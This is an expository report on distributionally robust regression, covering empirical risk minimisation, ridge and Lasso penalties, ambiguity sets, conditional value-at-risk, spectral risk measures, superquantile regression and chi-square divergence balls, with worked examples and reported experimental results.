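# Distributionally robust regression and its effect on generalisation

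## Fitting a regression to the average and to the worst case

Regression predicts a number from other numbers, such as the price of a house from its size and age. An ordinary regression picks the model with the smallest average error on the observed data. Distributionally robust regression considers a set of distributions close to the data, finds the largest average error each model has on any of them, and picks the model for which that error is smallest. This model is usually less accurate on the observed data, but the hope is that it generalises better, meaning that it predicts well on data not used to fit it.

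### Ordinary regression and its penalties

Each observation in a regression dataset has a vector $x$ of known features and a response $y$, the number to predict. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, $x^\top\beta$, usually together with a constant called the intercept. The residual is the difference between the response and the prediction, and a loss function measures how bad that error is. Squared loss is the square of the residual and absolute loss is its absolute value, so an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1 under squared loss and ten times as much under absolute loss.

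The risk of a fitted model is its expected loss under a stated distribution. The same model can have a low risk under one distribution and a high risk under another. We cannot compute the risk under an unknown distribution, so ordinary regression instead minimises the average loss over the $n$ training observations. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Suppose a train arrives 0, 0 and 6 minutes late on three days, and we fit a model with only an intercept. Under squared loss, ERM predicts the mean, 2 minutes, with an average loss of 8. Under absolute loss, it predicts the median, 0 minutes, with an average loss of 2.

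With several features, ERM can determine the coefficients poorly. For example, two thermometers side by side might be used to predict the temperature an hour later. If they always agreed in the training data, the coefficient pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (4, −3) all give the same predictions there, and so the same training loss. If one thermometer later drifts by a degree, the pair (4, −3) changes the prediction by three or four degrees, depending on which one drifted. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that least-squares coefficients are likely to be unsatisfactory when features are correlated like this, and proposed slightly biased estimates with a smaller mean square error.

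Their method, ridge regression, adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The sum of squares is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 1 for (1, 0) and 25 for (4, −3), so ridge weights the two thermometers equally. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the Lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, $\sum_j|\beta_j|$. That sum is 1 for both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and 7 for (4, −3). The Lasso tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge shrinks them but keeps every feature. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that practitioners normally leave the intercept out of the ridge penalty and rescale every feature to variance 1, since otherwise changing a feature's units from metres to centimetres would change the fit.

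### Why a model does worse in use than in training

A model fitted by ERM tends to have a higher loss in use than in training, for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it. ERM chooses the coefficients that best fit the sample, including its random quirks, so the fitted model's training loss underestimates its risk on average. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that machine learning researchers call this effect overfitting and decision analysts call it the "optimizer's curse". The second reason is distribution shift, a difference between the source, which produced the training data, and the target, on which people use the model. This can happen because a thermometer ages or the railway changes its timetable, for example.

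For the intercept-only model with squared loss both effects have exact formulas. Let the responses be independent with variance $\sigma^2$ in source and target alike, and let the target mean differ from the source mean by $m$. The sample mean then has an expected training loss of $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, and its expected risk on the target is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+m^2 .$$

No model can remove the $\sigma^2$ term. The second term comes from sampling noise and the third from shift. Without shift, the risk is twice the training loss at $n=3$ and only 2 per cent above it at $n=100$. More source data do not reduce $m^2$. Evidence that a method handles sampling noise is therefore not evidence that it handles shift, or vice versa.

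### The worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the training average with a maximum over a set of distributions $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(y-x^\top\beta)\big].$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The expectation is the risk of the coefficients $\beta$ under one distribution $Q$, with $\ell$ as the loss. The maximum over $Q$ is the worst-case risk of $\beta$, and the worst $Q$ may depend on $\beta$. The minimum then selects the coefficients with the lowest worst-case risk. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) studies this problem with squared loss. "Robust" has a different meaning in classical robust statistics, where it refers to protection from outliers in the training data.

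If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample, the problem is ERM. If it contains every distribution on some range of values, DRO becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst data value and ignores how likely that value is. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) therefore places DRO between optimisation under a known distribution and robust optimisation, with the choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determining how close it is to each.

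Most work on regression uses one of two families of sets. The first keeps the observed data points and changes their weights. If the three days in the train example can take any weights that sum to one, the prediction with the lowest worst-case risk under squared loss is 3 minutes, which gives each day a loss of 9. Compared with ERM, the largest loss falls from 16 to 9 and the average rises from 8 to 9. Limiting each day's weight to at most 0.4 gives a prediction closer to ERM's, 2.4 minutes, with an average loss of 8.16. With such a cap, the worst-case risk is the conditional value-at-risk, an average of the largest losses. Sets that instead limit the total departure from equal weights are called divergence balls.

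The second family moves the data points. A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions that can be reached from the sample by shifting probability mass, with a limit on the total movement. It can therefore include values that nobody has observed, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) cites as an advantage. Reweighting can make a six-minute delay more common but cannot produce one of seven minutes. The two families can also change a fit in opposite directions. Reweighting the three delays raised the ERM prediction of 2 minutes. If each delay may instead shift by up to one minute, the worst-case squared loss on a day with residual $r$ is $(|r|+1)^2=r^2+2|r|+1$. The extra term $2|r|$ is an absolute loss, which favours the median, so the best prediction drops to 1.67 minutes.

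A ball of radius zero gives ERM. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius shrinks to zero while the sample converges to the true distribution, DRO eventually minimises the true risk. This schedule suits sampling noise but fails under distribution shift, because a shrinking ball around the source eventually excludes the target. The worst-case risk is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the target risk only if the target lies inside the ambiguity set. For an inventory problem, *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) traces the loss of this guarantee to both estimation error and shift.

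### Norms and dual norms

A limit on movement needs a measure of length. A norm is such a measure: it is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. For a change $\Delta=(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$ in two features, the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2}$, the maximum norm is the larger of $|\Delta_1|$ and $|\Delta_2|$, and the sum norm is $|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|$. The dual norm measures coefficients. It is the most that a linear predictor can change when its input moves by one unit:

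$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 1}\beta^\top\Delta .$$

The thermometer coefficients (4, −3) show how much the answer depends on the norm for the input.

| Limit on the movement of the features | Worst move | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm at most 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 |
| Maximum norm at most 1 | (1, −1) | 7 |
| Sum norm at most 1 | (1, 0) | 4 |

With the pair (0.5, 0.5), the three changes are about 0.71, 1 and 0.5. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which the Lasso penalises. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and ridge regression penalises its square.

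If the features of one observation can move by a distance of up to $\delta$, the size of its residual can grow from $|r|$ to a maximum of $|r|+\delta\|\beta\|_*$. Large coefficients therefore raise the worst-case risk even when they fit the sample perfectly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that if the disturbance in each feature column has its own limit, minimising the worst-case length of the whole residual vector is exactly equivalent to minimising its ordinary length plus a weighted sum of absolute coefficients, which is a lasso-type penalty.

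### Origins

The worst-case rule is older than its use in regression. Abraham Wald defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax rules in 1939, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*; the same rule is called "maximin" when the outcomes are gains. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) applied results on two-person zero-sum games to statistical decisions and proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. In 1958 Herbert Scarf took the worst case over distributions in an inventory problem, where a merchant must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to do so, and credit Delage and Ye with the name DRO. Robust optimisation developed in parallel from the 1970s and revived in the late 1990s. By 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues were building ambiguity sets as neighbourhoods of a reference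 distribution, typically the observed sample. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have since studied such sets as a form of regularisation, the general term for penalties like those of ridge and the Lasso.

Scarf's problem also prompted an early version of the lasting complaint that DRO is too pessimistic. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) set out his solution in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. If demand has a mean and a standard deviation of 50, and a merchant buys at 1, sells at 10 and throws the leftovers away, Scarf's formula gives an order of 117 units. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of 33 with probability 0.9 and of 200 with probability 0.1, which hardly resembles the demand at any real shop. Yet if demand follows an exponential distribution with the same mean and variance, the best order is 115. At a selling price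 of 100 the two orders are 296 and 230, and the complaint is stronger. An implausible worst case is thus weak evidence against a method, which should be judged by the decision it produces. There was a better reason to move on from Scarf's set. More data only sharpen the estimates of the mean and variance and leave the odd two-point distributions in the set, whereas a ball around the sample can shrink as the sample grows.

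### Three properties called stability

People who recommend worst-case fitting often say that it makes models more stable. "Stable" can refer to at least three properties, and the example of the late train shows how they differ.

The worst-case prediction of 3 minutes gives the same squared loss of 9 on all three data points, whereas the losses under empirical risk minimisation (ERM) are spread out, at 4, 4 and 16.

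Another is a small change in the fitted model from one sample to the next, and here the same worst-case fit does worse than ERM. If the third delay had been 12 minutes instead of 6, the ERM prediction would have risen from 2 to 4 and the worst-case prediction from 3 to 6, because only the smallest and largest delays matter when the weights are unrestricted. In Tibshirani's simulations, the Lasso appeared to have the stability of ridge regression. However, in the same paper that derives the Lasso from a worst-case objective, Xu and colleagues proved that no method that favours zero coefficients can be algorithmically stable, a property that limits the effect of any single training observation. The two findings are compatible because a method can behave well in a set of simulations without having a guarantee for every possible dataset.

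The remaining sense of generalisation is a small change in risk under distribution shift. If six-minute delays go from a third of all days to two thirds, the risk of predicting 2 minutes rises from 8 to 12, while the risk of predicting 3 stays at 9. But a constant risk is not necessarily low. Predicting 3 has a lower risk than predicting 2 only when trains are late on more than five days in twelve. If the trains are always on time, predicting 3 still has a risk of 9, while ERM's prediction of 2 has a risk of 4.

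## Conditional value-at-risk and the average of the largest losses

In the train example, capping each day's weight at 0.4 turned the worst-case risk into conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that investors use to compare the bad outcomes of different portfolios.

### Definition and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Let the tail fraction α be a number above 0 and at most 1. The CVaR of a loss is the average of its largest values, those in the top fraction α. The losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. With α = 1/2, their CVaR is the mean of 3 and 10, which is 6.5. With α = 3/8, the tail holds one and a half losses, so the 3 counts half and the CVaR is (10 + 1.5)/1.5, or about 7.67. The general definition uses the quantile $Q(s)$, the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $s$:

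$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q(s)\,ds .$$

The quantile $Q(1-\alpha)$, where the tail begins, is called value-at-risk. CVaR is also called superquantile or expected shortfall. Many papers index it by $p=1-\alpha$, so a model trained at $p=0.9$ has a tail fraction of 0.1.

This definition is awkward to minimise, because the point where the tail begins moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, solved the problem with a formula that finds the threshold and the CVaR together:

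$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(t)_+$ equals $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the four losses and α = 1/2, the expression in braces is 8 at $\eta=0$, 7 at $\eta=1$, 6.5 at both $\eta=2$ and $\eta=3$, and 10 at $\eta=10$. Its slope is $1 - s/\alpha$, where $s$ is the share of losses above $\eta$, so it falls while $s$ is greater than α and rises once $s$ is smaller. It is flat between 2 and 3 because any threshold there separates the top half of the losses from the bottom half. The left end of this flat interval, 2, is the value-at-risk.

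The 1999 proof assumed a loss with a continuous distribution, which a finite training sample never has. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to the discrete case. In a regression with $n$ observations, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\beta,\,\eta}\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)-\eta\big)_+ .$$

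Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint minimisation gives the same coefficients as minimising the CVaR directly. They also showed that the problem is convex if the loss is convex in the coefficients, as squared and absolute loss are, so every local minimum is a global one. With absolute loss, it is a linear programme. Value-at-risk is generally not convex and can have several local minima.

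### The same number as a worst-case mean

Now suppose an opponent may reweight the data to make the mean loss as large as possible, but may not give any point more than 1/α times its original weight of $1/n$. The opponent solves

$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

This is a linear programme, and every linear programme with an optimal solution has a dual problem with the same optimal value. To form the dual, attach a variable $\eta$ to the condition that the weights sum to one and a variable $u_i\ge 0$ to each cap:

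$$\min_{\eta,\,u}\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\ge \ell_i-\eta,\quad u_i\ge 0.$$

The smallest allowed $u_i$ is $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$, and substituting it gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. CVaR is therefore the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set of capped weights.

One half of the argument needs no theorem. For any allowed weights and any $\eta$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\le\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ .$$

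The two sides are equal only if every loss above $\eta$ has the maximum weight and every loss below $\eta$ has zero weight. The worst weights therefore put as much weight as allowed on the largest loss, then on the next largest, and so on until they sum to one.

| Tail fraction α | Largest weight allowed | Worst weights on 1, 2, 3, 10 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |
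| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 6.5 |
| 3/8 | 2/3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 7.67 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 |

The limit of 0.4 in the train example corresponds to α = 5/6. When αn is a whole number, CVaR is the mean of the αn largest losses. Bertsimas and Paskov minimise this mean to make regressions vary less between samples. Which points have the largest losses depends on the coefficients, so when a fit improves on some points, others become the worst.

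The CVaR can exceed the mean by more when the losses are more spread out. If the losses are all equal, reweighting them doesn't change their average. The excess is at most the standard deviation of the loss divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, as Rockafellar, Royset and Miranda (2013) proved in *Superquantile regression with applications to buffered reliability, uncertainty quantification, and conditional value-at-risk*. For the four losses and α = 1/2, the bound is 9 and the actual value is 6.5.

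### A limit on the loss of every large subgroup

Because the weights are capped, the CVaR bounds the mean loss of every group of $k$ points, where $k$ is at least $\alpha n$. The group's mean loss gives each member a weight of $1/k$ and every other point a weight of zero. Since $1/k$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$, the opponent could have chosen these weights, so the group's mean loss cannot exceed the CVaR. This holds even for groups that nobody recorded in the data. With the four losses and $\alpha = 1/2$, each of the six pairs has a mean loss of at most 6.5. The bound does not cover a single point, which is only a quarter of the data and can have a loss of 10.

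The same reasoning covers some distribution shifts. If no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common in the target distribution as in the source, a model's risk on the target is at most its CVaR on the source. The guarantee does not cover a target with feature values that never occur in the source, or one where the same features go with different responses than in the source.

The limit is loose for most groups. Only the pair of 3 and 10 reaches 6.5, while the pair of 1 and 10 has a mean loss of 5.5 and the pair of 1 and 2 has 1.5. Groups defined by age or region usually contain both easy and hard cases, like the pair of 1 and 10. Minimising CVaR can therefore reduce average accuracy to protect a collection of hard cases that will never make up a target population on their own. An analyst who knows which groups matter can cap the weights of groups instead of points. *Superquantiles at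 Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022) describes this for models trained on data from many mobile devices, where no device may count for more than a fixed multiple of its share in training.

They also give a small regression example in which protecting against the largest losses raises the average error considerably. Four fifths of the points follow one quadratic curve plus noise, the remaining fifth follow a very different one, and a single quadratic is fitted to all of them. Compared with ordinary least squares, minimising the CVaR of the squared loss with α = 0.1 reduced the 95th percentile of the absolute residuals from 24.00 to 17.83 and the 90th percentile from 17.29 to 15.93. But the 80th percentile rose from 9.73 to 13.94, and the mean rose by 47 per cent, from 7.23 to 10.62. No single quadratic fits both groups, so improving the fit for the minority worsens it for the majority.

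### Coherent and spectral risk measures

CVaR is one of a large class of ways to summarise a set of losses in one number. A summary $\rho$ is a coherent risk measure if it satisfies four rules:

- If no loss gets larger, $\rho$ does not increase.
- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to $\rho$.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies $\rho$ by that number.
- The value of $\rho$ for the sum of two losses is at most the sum of its values for each.

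The value-at-risk of two combined losses can exceed the sum of their separate values-at-risk. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.08 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.1, each loan has a value-at-risk of 0, because 0.08 is less than α. The chance that at least one fails is about 0.15, so their combined value-at-risk is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each loan and 106.4 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 160.

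A general theorem connects the four rules to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). On a finite set of data points, $\rho$ is coherent exactly when there is some closed set of weight vectors $\mathcal{U}$ for which

$$\rho(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i .$$

Every worst-case mean obeys the rules, because each weighted mean obeys them and taking the largest preserves them. The last rule is preserved because the weights that are worst for a sum need not be worst for its parts. Conversely, the third and fourth rules make $\rho$ the upper envelope of a family of linear functions. By the first rule, their coefficients cannot be negative, and by the second, the coefficients of each function sum to one, so each function is a mean under some distribution. In *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004) developed representation theorems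 for risk functions on general spaces of random losses.

Anyone who accepts the four rules is therefore already minimising a worst-case risk. This is a weaker argument for DRO than it may seem, because the ordinary mean also satisfies the rules, with an ambiguity set that contains only the empirical distribution. So the theorem is no reason to prefer CVaR to ERM.

CVaR gives equal weight to all the losses in the tail and none to the rest, so the weights change abruptly. Spectral risk measures instead sort the losses from smallest to largest and apply weights $\sigma_1\le\dots\le\sigma_n$ that sum to one. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023), the matching ambiguity set contains every reordering of these weights and all mixtures of the reorderings. With weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the spectral risk of the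 four losses is 5.4.

Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs. The CVaR of the top $k$ losses gives each of them a weight of $1/k$, so mixing several CVaRs produces weights that rise in steps with the size of the loss. The top $k$ losses get a share $k(\sigma_{n-k+1}-\sigma_{n-k})$ of the mixture, with $\sigma_0=0$. In the example, the shares are 0.4 for all four losses, 0.3 for the top three, 0.2 for the top two and 0.1 for the largest alone. The corresponding CVaRs are 4, 5, 6.5 and 10, and their mixture is again 5.4. The second-order superquantile is a spectral risk measure that averages the CVaRs of all tail fractions below α, so it puts more weight on the largest losses than the CVaR at α does. *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, by Rockafellar and Royset, covers its theory. The worst-case expected loss over a chi-square or KL divergence ball is the largest of many such mixtures,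 so bounds proved for CVaR often carry over to it.

### Quantile and superquantile regression

Three methods with similar names use the tail of a distribution in different ways. Only the one described so far, minimising the CVaR of the loss, is DRO in this report's sense. It uses the largest losses, so under squared loss a prediction that is far too high counts as much as one that is equally far too low.

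Quantile regression estimates a quantile of the response for given features. To estimate the level $1-\alpha$, it uses a penalty of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 1 for each unit by which it is too high. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty per unit is nine times as large for predictions that are too low. Rockafellar and colleagues point out that the fit depends only on the signs of the errors, so large parts of a dataset can change without affecting it.

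Their own method, superquantile regression, estimates the average of the highest responses for given features, for example the average delay in the worst tenth of journeys on a rainy day. The mean minimises an expected squared error and a quantile minimises an expected asymmetric absolute error, but no expected error of any kind has the tail average as its minimiser. Rockafellar and colleagues therefore built a different measure from the CVaRs of the error $Z=Y-f(X)$:

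$$\mathcal{E}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^1\max\{0,\mathrm{CVaR}_t(Z)\}\,dt-\mathbb{E}[Z].$$

If $f$ is a constant, the minimiser is the CVaR of the response. If $f$ is linear in the features, the problem splits into two steps. The first finds the slopes that minimise the gap between the second-order superquantile and the mean of the remainder, which is the response minus the slope terms. The second sets the intercept to the CVaR of that remainder. The authors see little need for the method if the noise has the same distribution for all feature values, since shifting a least-squares line upwards would be enough.

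An intercept-only example shows how much the methods differ. It starts with four trains that are 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes late, then changes one delay at a time. A delay of −20 means the train came 20 minutes early.

| Method, with α = 1/2 | Delays 1, 2, 3, 10 | Delays 1, 2, 3, 30 | Delays −20, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with squared loss | 4 | 9 | −1.25 |
| Minimising the CVaR of the squared loss | 5.5 | 15.5 | −5 |
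| Quantile regression | any value from 2 to 3 | any value from 2 to 3 | any value from 2 to 3 |
| Superquantile regression | 6.5 | 16.5 | 6.5 |

The early train lowers the CVaR fit to −5 and leaves superquantile regression at 6.5, because an unusually early train is a large loss for any sensible prediction but not a high response. Superquantile regression suits a traveller who wants to know how bad a late day could be. The CVaR fit instead gives the single prediction that keeps the largest errors small.

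When α is very small, superquantile regression can leave the slope undetermined. Rockafellar and colleagues give the example of three equally likely points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1). If α is below 1/3, any line through the middle point with a slope between −1 and 1 is optimal, since every such line passes through or above the other two points. Least squares gives a unique slope of 0.

### What minimising CVaR did to regression errors

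In *Superquantile-based learning*, Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2022) tested the first of these methods, which they also call superquantile regression, on three public datasets: Cpu-small, Abalone and Boston Housing. They trained on 80 per cent of each dataset and tested on the rest. The ERM and CVaR models all used squared loss and the same small ridge penalty, and α ranged from 0.7 down to 0.01.

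As α fell, the upper part of the test losses moved down. The 90th percentile was lower than under ERM, and much lower on Cpu-small, while the average loss got worse. The exceptions were the two smallest tail fractions on Boston Housing, 0.05 and 0.01, where the CVaR model did not lower even the 90th percentile. The authors advise against such small values because they restrict the fit to too few cases. Boston Housing has only 506 rows, so a training set of about 404 leaves about 20 losses in the tail at α = 0.05 and about four at α = 0.01, which is very little data for estimating coefficients for 13 features.

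*First-Order Optimization for Superquantile-Based Supervised Learning* (Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, gives figures for the trade-off. The task was to predict the critical temperature of 21,263 superconductors from ten features, again with a fifth of the data for testing.

| Fit | Mean test residual | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
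|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.5 | 35.8 | 42.7 | 55.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 53.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 18.1 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.5 | 41.4 | 53.6 |

With α = 0.2, the mean rose by about 5 per cent and the upper percentiles fell by 3 to 4 per cent. Reducing α to 0.05 raised the mean by almost 15 per cent and made the 90th percentile worse than under ERM, while the 99th percentile hardly improved further. So most of the benefit came from the mildest setting. The table has no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

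The gains were much larger on artificial data with two kinds of noise, one centred on 0 for 80 per cent of the points and one centred on 10 for the rest. With α = 0.1, the 90th percentile of the squared residuals fell from 60.2 to 37.7, but the mean rose from 16.45 to 23.7 and the median from 5.55 to 22.5. Moving the fit from the mean of the noise, 2, to the midpoint between the two centres, 5, would produce roughly these changes. Here too the smallest α was not the best even for the tail, because α = 0.3 gave a 90th percentile of 36.6.

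The training and test data shared a distribution in all these tests, so the results show a change in the shape of the errors, not resistance to distribution shift. In the 2022 paper, Laguel and colleagues did test shift, but for classification. They trained logistic regressions on ten datasets after removing most of the majority class, tuned α by cross-validation, and tested the models on data with the original balance. The CVaR model had a lower test loss on seven datasets, but it was more accurate on only five and less accurate on four. Its loss on Adult and Electricity was 0.693, or ln 2, which is the loss of a model that always gives both classes a probability of one half. Some of the improvement in loss therefore seems to come from less confident predictions rather than more accurate ones.

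### Why small batches bias the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for fitting large models, repeatedly picks a small random batch of data and takes a step in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. For ERM, this direction is right on average because the average of many batch means is the overall mean. For CVaR, it is not. With a batch of one, for example, the largest loss in the batch is its only loss, so the average direction is exactly that of ERM, as Mehta and colleagues note.

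Larger batches reduce the error gradually. For the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 and α = 1/2, the true CVaR is 6.5. If each batch is an independent random draw with replacement, the average batch CVaR is 4 for a batch of one, 5.75 for a batch of two and 6.09 for a batch of four. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, traced the bias to the threshold $\eta$. The true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data, while each batch's CVaR uses the threshold that minimises it. An average of separate minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average, so the average batch CVaR is at most the true CVaR.

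If all losses lie between 0 and $B$, the bias for a batch of size $m$ is at most a constant times $B\min\{1,(\alpha m)^{-1/2}\}$, and Levy and colleagues showed that the bias reaches this order for some loss distributions. For a given $B$, this bound depends only on $\alpha m$, the expected number of tail points in a batch. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a batch of 100 contains one tail point on average. The bound improves to order $1/m$ if the quantiles of the loss change smoothly.

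Experimental results differ on how much this matters. Levy and colleagues found the bias negligible with batches as small as 10 when classifying images of digits and ImageNet images. Laguel and colleagues also classified digits, with α = 0.2, and found that at batch sizes from 10 to 1,000, SGD levelled off above the value that a full-data method reached. For regression, Mehta and colleagues minimised CVaR and two other spectral risk measures under squared loss, with an added penalty on unequal weights. On all five datasets, SGD with batches of 64 failed to converge at any learning rate. The results probably differ partly because of the precision required. Mehta and colleagues tracked convergence down to errors of about one part in a hundred million, and a bias too small to affect test accuracy can still prevent SGD from reaching that level.

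SGD can remove the bias by treating $\eta$ as one more parameter that all batches share. But then only about a fraction α of the points in a batch affect the coefficients, and their gradients are multiplied by 1/α, so the steps are noisy. The method of Mehta and colleagues instead stores a recent loss for every training point and computes the worst-case weights from the whole table. For most regression datasets, the simplest solution is to use all the data at every step, since finding the largest losses takes time proportional to $n$.

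The same inequality applies to the training sample, because it is also a batch from the source. For a fixed model, the CVaR on the sample is on average no higher than the CVaR on the source, and a limit on subgroup losses that holds in the sample can fail on new data. Laguel and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses and model classes that are not too large, the source CVaR of the fitted model converges to the lowest value in the class as the sample grows. At any given sample size, however, a smaller α leaves fewer losses for estimating the tail.

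## Divergence balls and the penalty on the variance of the loss

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) caps the weight of each data point separately, whereas a divergence ball limits the total departure from equal weights. A large change to one weight therefore leaves less room to change the others. For small balls, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses.

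### The chi-square and KL balls

If the weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ sum to one, the ratio $nq_i$ is 1 for a point that keeps its original weight and 2 for a point whose weight doubles. A φ-divergence applies a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$ to these ratios and takes the average:

$$D_\varphi(q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(nq_i).$$

The divergence ball of radius ε contains all weights with $D_\varphi(q)\le\varepsilon$. The chi-square ball uses $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball uses $\varphi(t)=t\log t$, which makes the divergence $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$. Some papers omit the factor ½ in the chi-square divergence, which doubles the radius of the same ball. CVaR also corresponds to a divergence ball, with a $\varphi$ that is zero up to 1/α and infinite above it.

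Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, write the chi-square radius as $\rho/n$, so the ball shrinks as the sample grows. The ball contains the distribution that puts equal weight on $k$ of the points and none on the rest only if $\tfrac12(n/k-1)\le\rho/n$. With 1,000 points and $\rho=5$, $k$ must be at least 991. To include the distributions that put equal weight on any half of the points, the ball needs a radius of ½, or $\rho=500$. With a fixed $\rho$, the ball therefore gives almost no protection if the make-up of the population changes.

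### From the worst case to the standard deviation

Write each weight as $q_i=1/n+u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, so subtracting the mean loss $\bar\ell$ from every loss does not affect their contribution:

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

In these terms, the limit on the chi-square divergence is $\sum_i u_i^2\le 2\rho/n^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the lengths of the two vectors. The vector of changes has a length of at most $\sqrt{2\rho}/n$. The vector of deviations $\ell_i-\bar\ell$ has length $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}}$, where Var is the variance of the losses on the sample, with division by $n$. Hence

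$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}{n}} .$$

The two sides are equal when the changes are proportional to the deviations and use the whole allowance:

$$q_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n\,\mathrm{Var}}}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\right).$$

The losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12.5. With $\rho=0.5$, the penalty is $\sqrt{3.125}$, or about 1.77, so the worst-case risk is about 5.77. The weights increase linearly with the loss, whereas CVaR's weights jump from zero to the cap.

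The formula is exact only while none of these weights is negative. The smallest loss has the smallest weight, which reaches zero when

$$2\rho=\frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}}{(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

For the four losses, this happens at $\rho=2.78$. For larger $\rho$, the opponent cannot take any more weight from the smallest loss, so the formula overstates the worst case.

| ρ | Worst weights on 1, 2, 3, 10 | Worst-case risk | Mean plus penalty |
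|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.46 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| 2.78 | 0, 0.08, 0.17, 0.75 | 8.17 | 8.17 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.07, 0.93 | 9.53 | 9.59 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 10.12 |

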